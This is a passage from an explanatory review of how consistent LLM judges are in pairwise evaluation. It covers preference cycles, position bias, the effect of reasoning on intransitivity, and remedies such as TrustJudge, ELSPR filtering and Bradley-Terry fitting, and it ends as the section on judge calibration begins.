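Madur's study comes closest to the missing test, though it concerns moral judgments. It gave five models two wordings of each of ten moral scenarios and compared their yes-or-no verdicts, first with thinking off or at its lowest setting, then with thinking on. The two wordings got the same verdict in 48 of 50 pairs with thinking off or at its lowest, and in 46 with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each dropped from ten matches to nine, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 didn't change. A difference of two pairs could easily be due to chance. The study reworded only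 the scenarios and kept the instruction fixed, and Claude averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per reply across the full set of scenarios.

A useful test on preferences would need many more items than the preference task in JudgeSense, which has 130, each shown in both orders. For 13 of the 20 judges in its average, that was too few to reliably detect a loss as small as the one measured. To find out whether reasoning halves a typical loss of 4.5 points, a test would have to detect a difference of about 2 points between two such measurements.

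## How often do verdicts form cycles, and why?

In two 2026 studies that showed judges each pair in only one order, roughly 1–5% of sets of three items formed cycles. A third study counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Its judges produced no cycles, but their verdicts on up to 29% of sets were inconsistent with any ranking. Most of these contradictions probably involve answers of similar quality, and many are verdicts that change with the order, counted in a different way.

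### Three intransitive triads

A triad is three answers and the verdicts on all three pairs. If the judge always picks a winner, checking triads is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Either verdict on A and C then creates a cycle of three, among A, C and D if it prefers A, or among A, B and C if it prefers C.

With ties allowed, each pair has three possible verdicts, so a triad has 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of them fit a ranking. The other 14 are intransitive:

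- **Pure cycle** (2 patterns): A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.
- **Mixed case** (6 patterns): A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C.
- **Tie case** (6 patterns): A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C.

The tie case isn't necessarily a mistake. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) points out that A and C can be far enough apart for a judge to separate them even when B is too close to each of them to tell apart. The scores of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 in the earlier example produce this pattern.

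### What coin flips would produce

If a judge guesses between three equally good answers and must pick a winner for each pair, there are eight equally likely patterns of verdicts. Two of them are cycles, so the judge forms a cycle in 1 of 4 triads on average.

The rates change if the judge sees both orders and a disagreement counts as a tie. Two coin flips disagree half of the time, so each pair ends in a tie with probability 1/2 and in a win for either answer with probability 1/4:

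pure cycle: 2 · (1/4)³ = 1/32
mixed case: 6 · (1/4)² · (1/2) = 3/16
tie case: 6 · (1/4) · (1/2)² = 3/8

The guessing judge now forms a pure cycle in only 3% of triads, but 59% of triads are intransitive in some way. If a judge ties each pair with probability t and otherwise guesses, the three rates are (1 − t)³/4, 3t(1 − t)²/2 and 3t²(1 − t):

| Share of pairs tied | Pure cycle | Mixed case | Tie case |
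|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 4.8% | 38.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that always picks the answer shown first belongs in the last row, because all its pairs end in ties and every triad is therefore transitive.

### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had these two models compare answers to the roughly 800 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. (They are a different group from the one behind *J4R*.) The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The researchers averaged the probability each judge gave to an answer over both orders of presentation, and called the pair a tie if the average fell between 47.5% and 52.5%.

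Their hard measure is the share of instructions on which the verdicts on three models' answers are intransitive. They also computed it without the tie zone, which leaves only pure cycles:

| Win rates of the three models on AlpacaEval | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
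| 51.3%, 26.5%, 25.6% | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| 29.7%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| 26.5%, 25.6%, 22.1% | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other most often when the three models it judged were closely matched. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tested every set of three from a pool of 20 models.

GPT-3.5-Turbo was intransitive on more than a fifth of instructions however far apart the models were, but nearly all of those violations depended on the tie zone. Swapping the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on over 96% of instructions, and averaging its probabilities across the two orders left many of them close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that, with the tie zone removed, other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, decided the verdicts. A bias of that kind produces a consistent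 ranking, so a weak judge can have very few cycles.

Another weakness of the hard measure is that it ignores how far each probability is from 50%. Suppose a judge gives A a 69% chance of beating B and B a 69% chance of beating C. As in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, this implies that A has an 83% chance of beating C. If the judge instead gives A a 49% chance against C, the hard measure without ties records a violation, just as it would at 0%, but at 51% it records none.

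The researchers' soft measure uses the probabilities themselves. It predicts each pair from the other two:

predicted P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A,C) − s(B,C)), where s = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the judge's probability that the first answer beats the second. If the judge in the example gives A a 60% chance against C, its verdicts on the other two pairs imply that A should beat B 40% of the time, not 69%. The soft measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average rose from 0.112 with the models far apart to 0.143 with all three close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 in every row, including the two in which that judge had fewer pure cycles than GPT-4-Turbo.

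Contradictions on single instructions mostly cancelled out in the models' overall win rates, where no three of the 20 models formed a cycle, but small mismatches remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Those rates imply that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Opus, but the judge gave it 72%. Such differences matter for benchmarks that rank models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. When each of the 20 models served as the opponent in turn, only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

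### Three studies from 2026

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used 30 articles with eight machine-written summaries each. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, chose the better of two summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance. They had to answer A or B without explanation, and the number of calls implies that they saw each pair in only one order.

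In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had three models of 7–8 billion parameters compare people instead of texts: which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. They report the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940:

ζ = 1 − (number of cycles) / (largest possible number of cycles)

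In a large set, at most about a quarter of triads can be cyclic, so the share of cyclic triads is roughly (1 − ζ)/4. The judges' ζ values ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

Brocai and Becker had six small judges compare school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality, with 200 texts in each collection. They used both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. The three studies found these shares of triads:

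| Study | Verdicts per pair | Pure cycles | Mixed cases | Tie cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | one order, no ties | 0.8–4.1% | – | – |
| Pokharel and colleagues | one order, ties not measured | 1.8–5.2% | – | – |
| Brocai and Becker | both orders, disagreement is a tie | 0.0% | 0–4.9% | 3.6–29.3% |

The pure-cycle rates in the first two rows are all far below the 25% expected from guessing. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless warn that these rates hide unreliable cases, because between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. The two sets of figures differ partly because each article's eight summaries make 56 triads, any of which can form a cycle. Llama's 0.8% rate on coherence therefore means an average of 0.45 cycles per article. If those cycles were scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one, and the actual figure was 33%.

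Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated. On coherence, 4.1% of its triads were cyclic. If those cycles were scattered at random, about 90% of articles would have at least one, but only half did, and on the worst article 30.4% of triads were cyclic. One odd verdict can cause such a cluster. If a judge's verdicts fit a ranking of eight summaries except that the last beats the first, that verdict creates six cycles, whereas an upset between two neighbours in the ranking creates none.

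Among the small models in *Can LLMs Rank?*, Llama-3-8B had the lowest cycle rate on every dataset, between 1.8% and 3.3%. A DeepSeek model distilled from R1 had rates of 3.7% to 4.6%. Some of these cycles may come from how the verdicts were extracted from the outputs. A model's decision sometimes contradicted its own explanation, and the researchers used a second model to settle which one counted.

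*Pair Difficulty Matters* found no pure cycles, which is unsurprising for Gemma-3-4B because most of its pairs were ties. It kept the same verdict after a swap on only 22% of the reading pairs, so the other 78% counted as ties. A guessing judge with that many ties would form pure cycles in 0.3% of triads and tie cases in 40%. Gemma had no pure cycles and 27.2% tie cases. GPT-5.4-mini's result is more informative because it tied on only 20% of reading pairs. Guessing would give 12.8% pure cycles at that tie rate, and it also had none. Its verdicts survived the swap on 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in human ratings and 66% of the closest, so its ties were mostly between texts with similar ratings. However, the reported percentages are consistent with samples of about 240 triads per judge in each collection, and a sample that small could contain no cycles even if the true rate were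 1%.

Across the judges and collections, the share of intransitive triads rose with the flip rate (a correlation of 0.93). Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity largely reflects the same indecision that a swap test detects. They also cite *TrustJudge* as reporting that ties cause 85–90% of transitivity violations.

### Counting the verdicts that must change

SAGE's measure of intransitivity overlaps with flips by construction. Each question has 30 verdicts because 15 pairs are judged in both orders. Feng and colleagues define weak total order violation (TOV) as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

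When a pair flips, its two verdicts cannot both fit the same ranking, so at least one has to change. No two pairs share a verdict, so these changes add up:

TOV ≥ number of flipped pairs = 15 × IPI

where IPI is the share of pairs that flip. The bound accounts for most of the published scores:

| Judge and set | 15 × IPI | TOV | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, easy | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
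| Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard | 3.75 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 6.54 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 5.94 | 6.36 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hard | 6.90 | 7.76 | 0.86 |
| Humans, hard | 4.98 | 6.52 | 1.54 |

On the easy set, flips explain almost all of Gemini's TOV. On the hard set, they explain 89% to 98% of TOV for each of the thirteen judges. A judge with a lower TOV than another may therefore only flip less often, and its verdicts on separate pairs may be no more consistent with each other.

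The remainder isn't an exact count of cycles either, because a contradiction that involves a flipped pair can be attributed to the flip. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever of A and C comes first. Changing one verdict makes A beat C in both orders and completes a ranking, so TOV is 1. The flip accounts for all of it, and the remainder is zero. Under Brocai and Becker's rule, A and C tie and the same six verdicts form a mixed case.

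For nine of the thirteen judges, the remainder on the hard set was largest in mathematics. Gemini-2.5-Pro's remainder was 0.77 in mathematics and at most 0.42 in the other categories. Ties are a plausible reason, because even a judge that never flips produces tie cases if it calls some pairs of matching results equal but not others.

TOV has one use that doesn't require separating flips from cycles. Feng and colleagues argue that if the correct verdicts fit a ranking, a judge must have made at least as many errors as its TOV. Under that assumption, at least 4.1 of Gemini's 30 verdicts (14%) were wrong on an average hard question.

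### Noise and position bias

Random errors are enough to produce cycles. Pokharel and colleagues derive how often this happens when the judge's errors on the three pairs are independent. Let A be better than B and B better than C, and let q be the probability that the judge gets a pair wrong:

P(cycle) = (1 − q(A,B)) · (1 − q(B,C)) · q(A,C) + q(A,B) · q(B,C) · (1 − q(A,C))

The first term is the cycle in which only the verdict on A and C is wrong. The second is the cycle in which that verdict is right and both others are wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a cycle falls quickly as the answers move apart:

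| Chance of the right verdict on A–B and B–C | On A–C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 24% |
| 69% | 83% | 16% |
| 88% | 98% | 3% |

Repeating the comparisons removes cycles of this type. If the judge is right more than half the time on every pair, the majority verdicts over many independent runs converge to the correct ranking.

Pokharel and colleagues doubt that noise on close pairs explains the cycles they found. Their theoretical model adds new items at the end of the ranking, so as the number of items grows, most triads contain items that are far apart and the cycle rate falls. In their data the rate stayed flat. But they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of the same people, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triads as the full set, whatever caused the cycles. The flat rate therefore doesn't show that closeness is unimportant.

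Position bias can create a cycle without any randomness. Suppose a judge scores the content of answer A at 0, B at 0.4 and C at 0.8, then adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. If each pair appears once, in alphabetical order, then on every run A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1, and C beats A by 0.3.

The same judge gives different results under other rules. If the researcher runs both orders and records disagreements as ties, A ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A, which is a tie case. Averaging the scores over the two orders cancels the bonus and gives a consistent ranking of C, B, A. If the bonus were 1.0 instead of 0.5, single verdicts in alphabetical order would give a transitive ranking of A, B, C, the reverse of the order by averaged score.

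In the most closely matched set of three models that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences stayed the same on 217 instructions when the order of the responses changed. Its preferences were intransitive on only one of these instructions (0.5%), compared with 67 of the roughly 590 others (11%). This difference overstates the effect of position bias, because the pairs whose verdicts flip are also the close ones, where noise causes cycles too.

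A better test compares averaging verdicts over both answer orders with showing the answers in a random order. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, though it may also have removed some random variation. The reduction was smallest for the closest set of models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations, as one would expect if averaging turned biased verdicts into ties.

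### Shifting criteria and real trade-offs

A judge can also produce a cycle by changing its criteria from pair to pair. In the ocean example, it might prefer "Dolphin and shark" to the longer answer because the user asked for two animals. It might then prefer the longer answer to "Octopus and blue whale, for example" because it names more species, and finally prefer the octopus and whale to the dolphin and shark because they are less obvious choices. Each reason is sound, and the judge would avoid the cycle by applying any one of them to all three pairs.

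Feng and colleagues call this situational preference. Their evidence is that a fixed rubric cut flips by 16.1% but TOV by only 11.0%. Since flips make up about nine tenths or more of TOV, the rest of TOV probably grew, perhaps because fewer flipped pairs were left to absorb contradictions. So this result is much better evidence that shifting criteria cause flips than that they cause cycles.

Xu and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4-Turbo, giving it a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. On the closest set of models, violations fell from 68 to 64, and pure cycles stayed at 23. They suggest that the checklists were too coarse to capture small differences between answers. Another possible explanation is that shifting criteria caused few of the violations.

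Even a judge with fixed criteria can form a cycle if it combines them by counting how many favour each answer. Suppose it scores three answers from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

A judge can produce a cycle even when it applies the same rule every time. Suppose it compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers the one that wins on two of the three. If A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, the three verdicts form a cycle. Repeating the prompt, swapping the answers or fixing the rubric would not remove it, because it doesn't come from random error, answer order or a changing rule.

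A judge that added up the scores would rate all three answers equal, but the cycle doesn't depend on that tie. If A's accuracy were 10, A would have the highest total, but a judge that counted how many criteria each answer wins would still give the same three verdicts.

The table also works if three readers replace the three criteria. Each reader has a consistent ranking, yet a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. They argue that Bradley-Terry models misrepresent groups of people whose tastes differ, because these models always impose one ranking. A pairwise judge trained on votes from many annotators could therefore reproduce a cycle that exists in the votes. The human verdicts on SAGE's hard set also came from different people, which may explain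 why humans had a larger remainder there than any of the thirteen judges.

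## Does reasoning remove cycles, and should they be removed?

Two 2025 studies ran the same judges with and without chain-of-thought reasoning and found more intransitive triads with it. Other methods remove most of these triads by changing how researchers read, combine or train on the verdicts. But some cycles may reflect real preferences that no ranking can express, so removing them isn't always an improvement.

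### The same judges with and without reasoning

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B compare answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. One prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict, and the other asked for the verdict alone. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers combined the verdicts from the two orders either by recording a tie if they disagreed, or by averaging the probabilities behind them and choosing the answer with the higher average.

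| Judge and method | Intransitive triads, with reasoning | Intransitive triads, without | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdicts | 2.6% | 2.2% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, averaged probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, averaged probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% | 80.0% | 76.5% |

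Reasoning raised both accuracy and intransitivity in all four rows, but the differences for GPT-4o are small enough that they could be due to chance. Six answers to each of 160 questions give 3,200 triads, so 0.4 points is about 13 triads, and triads from the same question are not independent because they share verdicts. GPT-4o's gain in accuracy also did not hold on RewardBench, where it was more accurate without reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%, with averaged probabilities).

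How replies were combined mattered far more than reasoning did. Averaging probabilities cut Llama's rate from 23.4% to 4.0%, partly because averages almost never tie exactly, which leaves only pure cycles to count.

### How accuracy and cycles can rise together

The accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons in which the human judges unanimously picked a winner. The triads also include close pairs, on which people disagree. Reasoning can therefore raise accuracy by correcting mistakes on clear pairs and still make the verdicts on close pairs less compatible with each other.

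A likely cause is sharpening, in which a judge's probabilities concentrate on one verdict once it has written a chain of thought, even if its overall preference is slight. Suppose that 60% of the chains a judge might write favour A over B, 60% favour B over C and 69% favour A over C. These percentages fit a single ranking. A judge with the same probabilities that writes no chain and always picks the more probable answer chooses A, B and A, so its verdicts are transitive. A judge that writes one chain per pair gives whichever verdict that chain supports, and forms a cycle 22% of the time.

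Sharpening also makes averaging less useful. Say a judge without reasoning gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 30% when A comes second. The average is 60%, so A wins. If a chain of thought pushes these to 100% and 0%, the average is 50%, which no longer reflects that the judge's preference was stronger when A came first. The table fits this explanation, since reasoning raised Llama's rate by about a fourteenth when the researchers compared verdicts but by about three quarters when they averaged probabilities. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

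### More stable pairs, more contradictions

Xu and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-4-Turbo. They tried several prompts on their most closely matched set of three models, using roughly 800 instructions. The table counts the instructions on which all three preferences survived a swap, and those on which the preferences were intransitive:

| Prompt | All three preferences survived a swap | Intransitive, near-even averages counted as ties | Intransitive, without that rule |
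|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning made more of one judge's preferences independent of order but more than doubled its intransitive cases. Brocai and Becker found that judges with more flips also had more intransitive triads, but that pattern didn't hold within this judge, so a lower flip rate doesn't guarantee fewer cycles.

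Nearly all of the increase in intransitivity came from instructions on which at least one preference changed with the order of the responses. Of the 301 instructions with no such change, only one was intransitive. Among the rest, the rate of intransitivity was about 30% with reasoning and 11% without. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because two firm but opposite verdicts average to about 50% and count as a tie, which conflicts with the verdicts on the other pairs. Sharpening can't explain the whole increase, since pure cycles also doubled.

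Adding a checklist to the reasoning prompt made the results worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the judge to apply its own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist's.

Both studies prompted ordinary chat models to reason. There is little evidence on models trained to reason. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had more cycles than Llama-3-8B, but the two models differ in more than reasoning. In SAGE, higher reasoning effort brought gpt-oss-120b's verdicts slightly closer to a single ranking. But that measure consists mostly of flips, so it can improve without any reduction in cycles. Testing a model trained to reason with reasoning on and off, and counting flips and cycles separately, would show whether its reasoning reduces cycles.

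### Scoring each answer alone

The surest way to prevent cycles is to give each answer a single score, as a scalar reward model does, because comparing scores always produces a ranking.

But a pointwise generative judge produces a probability for every possible score, and the guarantee holds only if the researcher reduces those probabilities to one number per answer before comparing answers. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give each answer any of three scores:

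| Answer | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

The three answers tie when we compare their average scores. They form a cycle when we compare which is more likely to get the higher score, because A outscores B in five of the nine combinations, B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. Nontransitive dice show the same effect. Such cycles are rare in practice. When Wang and colleagues compared scores in this way, at most 0.6% of triads were intransitive.

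Judges can be less accurate when they score each answer separately than when they compare answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o with reasoning was right on 83.6% of pairs when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and on 87.3% when it compared them. But Llama-3.1-8B was right on 81.5% when it scored answers separately on the same scale without reasoning, and its best result when naming the better answer was 80.0%.

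A judge can also rank all the answers in one reply, which rules out cycles and still lets it compare them. GPT-4o reached 86.8% accuracy on MT-Bench this way. When it first had to write out its preference on every pair, accuracy fell to 83.7%, but the order of the answers affected the ranking less.

### Breaking ties with probabilities

TrustJudge, a method that Wang and colleagues at Peking University and other institutions published in September 2025, keeps information that a single verdict discards. For pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer on a fine scale, such as 1 to 100. The method then takes the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts it back to the original scale:

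expected score = Σ s · P(s)

For example, take two answers that would both receive a 4 on a five-point scale. If the judge gives the first a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, its expected score is 4.4. If it gives the second a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, its expected score is 3.6, so comparing expected scores turns the tie into a clear preference for the first answer.

For pairwise judging, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total:

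| Outcome | A shown first | B shown first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Tie | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B wins | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The usual rule would record a tie here because the most probable verdict changes with the order, but TrustJudge picks A. An alternative version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

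With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, TrustJudge cut transitivity violations from 15.22% to 4.40%. The researchers measured violations in sets of four or five answers, so these figures aren't comparable with the shares of triads above. The method also reduced conflicts between the judge's scores and its pairwise verdicts from 23.32% to 14.89%.

Much of the first reduction probably comes from fewer ties, since ties caused most of the violations. Exact agreement with the reference verdicts rose by 1.19 to 6.85 points, depending on the model. However, a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so replacing such ties with coin flips would also raise agreement. Adding up pairwise probabilities does not guarantee a ranking either, as the remaining 4.40% shows.

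Using a judge's expected score (the probability-weighted average) instead of its most probable score helps less when the judge reasons first. If a chain of thought leaves nearly all the probability on one score, the two are almost the same. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, switching to the expected score raised Llama-3.1-8B's pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by 7.1 points without reasoning but only 3.1 with it.

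### Filtering the training data

Judges often learn from the verdicts of a stronger model, and may pick up its contradictions too. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, published in May 2025, remove contradictory verdicts before training. Their method treats the verdicts on each question as a tournament:

1. The stronger model judges every pair of answers in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
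2. An algorithm finds groups of answers that are tangled together, meaning that a chain of wins or ties leads from any answer in the group to any other and back.
3. Within each group, the method discards the original results and ranks the answers by their number of wins, with ties counting for both sides. Answers with equal totals tie.
4. It keeps only the training verdicts that agree with the rebuilt tournament.

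If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has one win. The rebuilt tournament then has three ties, and the filter drops all three verdicts because the standard prompt never produces a tie. In larger groups, the filter can drop more verdicts than it needs to. If four answers fit the ranking A, B, C, D except that D beats A, reversing that one result would restore the ranking. But A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so the filter also drops the verdicts on A against B and C against D.

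Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max as the stronger model, with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The filter kept about 80% of its verdicts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B judges on the filtered and unfiltered data and measured the share of answers in tangled groups:

| Measure | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in tangled groups | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Agreement with human annotators | 66.5% | 67.1% |

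The researchers tested each judge on questions from the dataset that supplied its training data. The ELSPR filter reduced the share of answers in tangled groups from about 60% to 47%, while dropping a random 20% of the verdicts left the share unchanged.

These percentages are high because the measure can be high even when few triads are cycles. If seven answers fit a ranking except that the last beats the first, cycles link all seven into one group, so the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triads are cycles. So Qwen2.5-Max's 67.96% doesn't mean that two thirds of its triads were intransitive.

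The filtered judges were much more consistent but barely closer to human preferences. The study shows that changing the training data can reduce a reasoning judge's contradictions. It doesn't show whether reasoning caused them, because all of these judges used a reasoning prompt.

### Fitting one ranking to all the results

Models can be ranked even when some verdicts are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues compared each of their 20 models with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the win rates, choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. These scores always produce a ranking, but they don't change the underlying verdicts.

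Say A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 60%. The best-fitting scores rank A first, B second and C third:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 57% |
| B beats C | 80% | 57% |
| A beats C | 40% | 63% |

The fit replaces a strong cycle with a weak ranking and gets the winner of the third pair wrong. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell that the verdicts conflict, and a developer who trains on the individual verdicts still gets the contradictory ones.

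The method brought leaderboards slightly closer to human rankings. With a correction for answer length, the correlations that Xu and colleagues report imply that it ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The standard method, which compares every model with one fixed opponent, ordered 17 differently. Comparing all pairs takes many matchups, so Xu and colleagues also designed a tournament that matches each new model mainly against those with similar scores. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes five matchups instead of about 20, with almost the same accuracy.

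### Cycles without mistakes

All these remedies treat cycles as errors to remove or average away. Yet a cycle can arise when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three readers rank the answers to the ocean question, where A is "Dolphin and shark", B is the longer list and C is "Octopus and blue whale, for example":

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants familiar animals, briefly named | A | B | C |
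| Wants many examples, then unusual ones | B | C | A |
| Wants unusual animals, then brevity | C | A | B |

Each reader is consistent, but the first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. A scalar reward model trained on equal numbers of these votes would give all three answers the same score. It would therefore predict that each answer in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, when the majority's choice actually gets 67% of the votes. A single judge that counts the criteria each answer wins can form the same cycle, as Yu and colleagues also point out.

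Some preference models can represent cycles. Wang and colleagues cite several, including *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (2024) and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024). For example, a model could give each answer a position on a circle instead of a line. If each answer beats those up to half a turn ahead of it, three evenly spaced answers form a cycle, while answers that all lie within half a turn still form a ranking.

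The practical objection to leaving cycles in place is that developers usually need a ranking. Standard reinforcement learning takes one number per answer, and a system that picks the best of several answers needs a winner. In a cycle, another answer always beats the one the policy moves towards. The objection is weaker if the policy can vary its answers. In the three-reader example, a policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins half the time against any single answer, so none of the three beats it. Training such a policy requires a method built around pairwise preferences instead of fixed rewards.

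Wang, Zhang and Choi consider the ability to represent cycles essential for modelling preferences in general. They still treat transitivity as a sign of a better judge, as long as there is no curated set of human preferences known to be intransitive.

### Separating real cycles from noise

Repeating the comparisons can separate the two, because noise around a true ranking has no preferred direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with independent verdicts, the ratio between the chances of the two possible cycles is

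P(A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) / P(B beats A, C beats B, A beats C) = e^((r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A))) = e⁰ = 1

Both cycles are therefore equally likely, whatever the scores. But if each answer beats the next 80% of the time, and the last beats the first just as often, one cycle appears in 51% of runs and its reverse in 0.8%. A strong imbalance between the two cycles over many runs means no single set of scores explains the verdicts. The researcher has to balance the order in which the answers are shown, since a judge that favors the first answer can produce the same cycle on every run.

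A cycle that passes this test could still come from a judge that changes its criteria between pairs. Giving the judge one fixed rubric for all three pairs would remove that cause. The most important check would then be to compare its verdicts with those of human readers who each judge all three pairs. If the readers' majority votes form the same cycle, the judge has reproduced a real group preference. If most readers share one ranking, the judge is wrong on at least one pair.

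There may be few real cycles. In the tests of GPT-4-Turbo, real cycles are most likely to be found among the instructions on which no preference changed with the order of the answers. Almost none of these instructions produced intransitive preferences under the plain prompts, with or without reasoning. The share was highest, at 10 in 181, when the prompt asked for reasoning, included a checklist and allowed ties. Removing cycles from a judge like this one would mostly remove noise. But these figures come from one judge, and a judge trained on the votes of people with different tastes could have many more real cycles.

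## Is a reasoning judge's confidence calibrated?

Most judges, with or without reasoning, are more confident than their accuracy justifies. In a test of 14 models, the strongest reasoning judges were less overconfident than ordinary chat models, partly because they were right more often, which left less room for overconfidence.

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. With a calibrated judge, a developer could accept the confident verdicts, send the doubtful ones to a human reader, and give doubtful pairs less weight in training.

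On a matter of taste, a judge is calibrated if its confidence in an answer matches the share of readers who prefer that answer. If 60% of readers prefer "Dolphin and shark" to the longer list of ocean animals, a calibrated judge is 60% confident in "Dolphin and shark". A judge that is 99% confident is overconfident, even though it picked the answer most readers prefer.

### Four sources of confidence

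| Source | How to obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number with its verdict | "85" |
| Verdict-token probability | Read the probability the network gives to the letter A rather than B | 99% |
| Agreement across runs | Run the same prompt several times and count the verdicts | 7 of 10 for A |
| Bradley-Terry probability | Apply the sigmoid to the gap between a scalar model's two scores | gap of 0.8, so 69% |

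The first three signals can give very different numbers for the same judge and the same pair. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that such signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, but models tend to give high numbers whatever the question. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of items. The form of the request also affects how much certainty a model expresses. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios that should have left it uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when asked to answer in words and in 80% when asked for a number.

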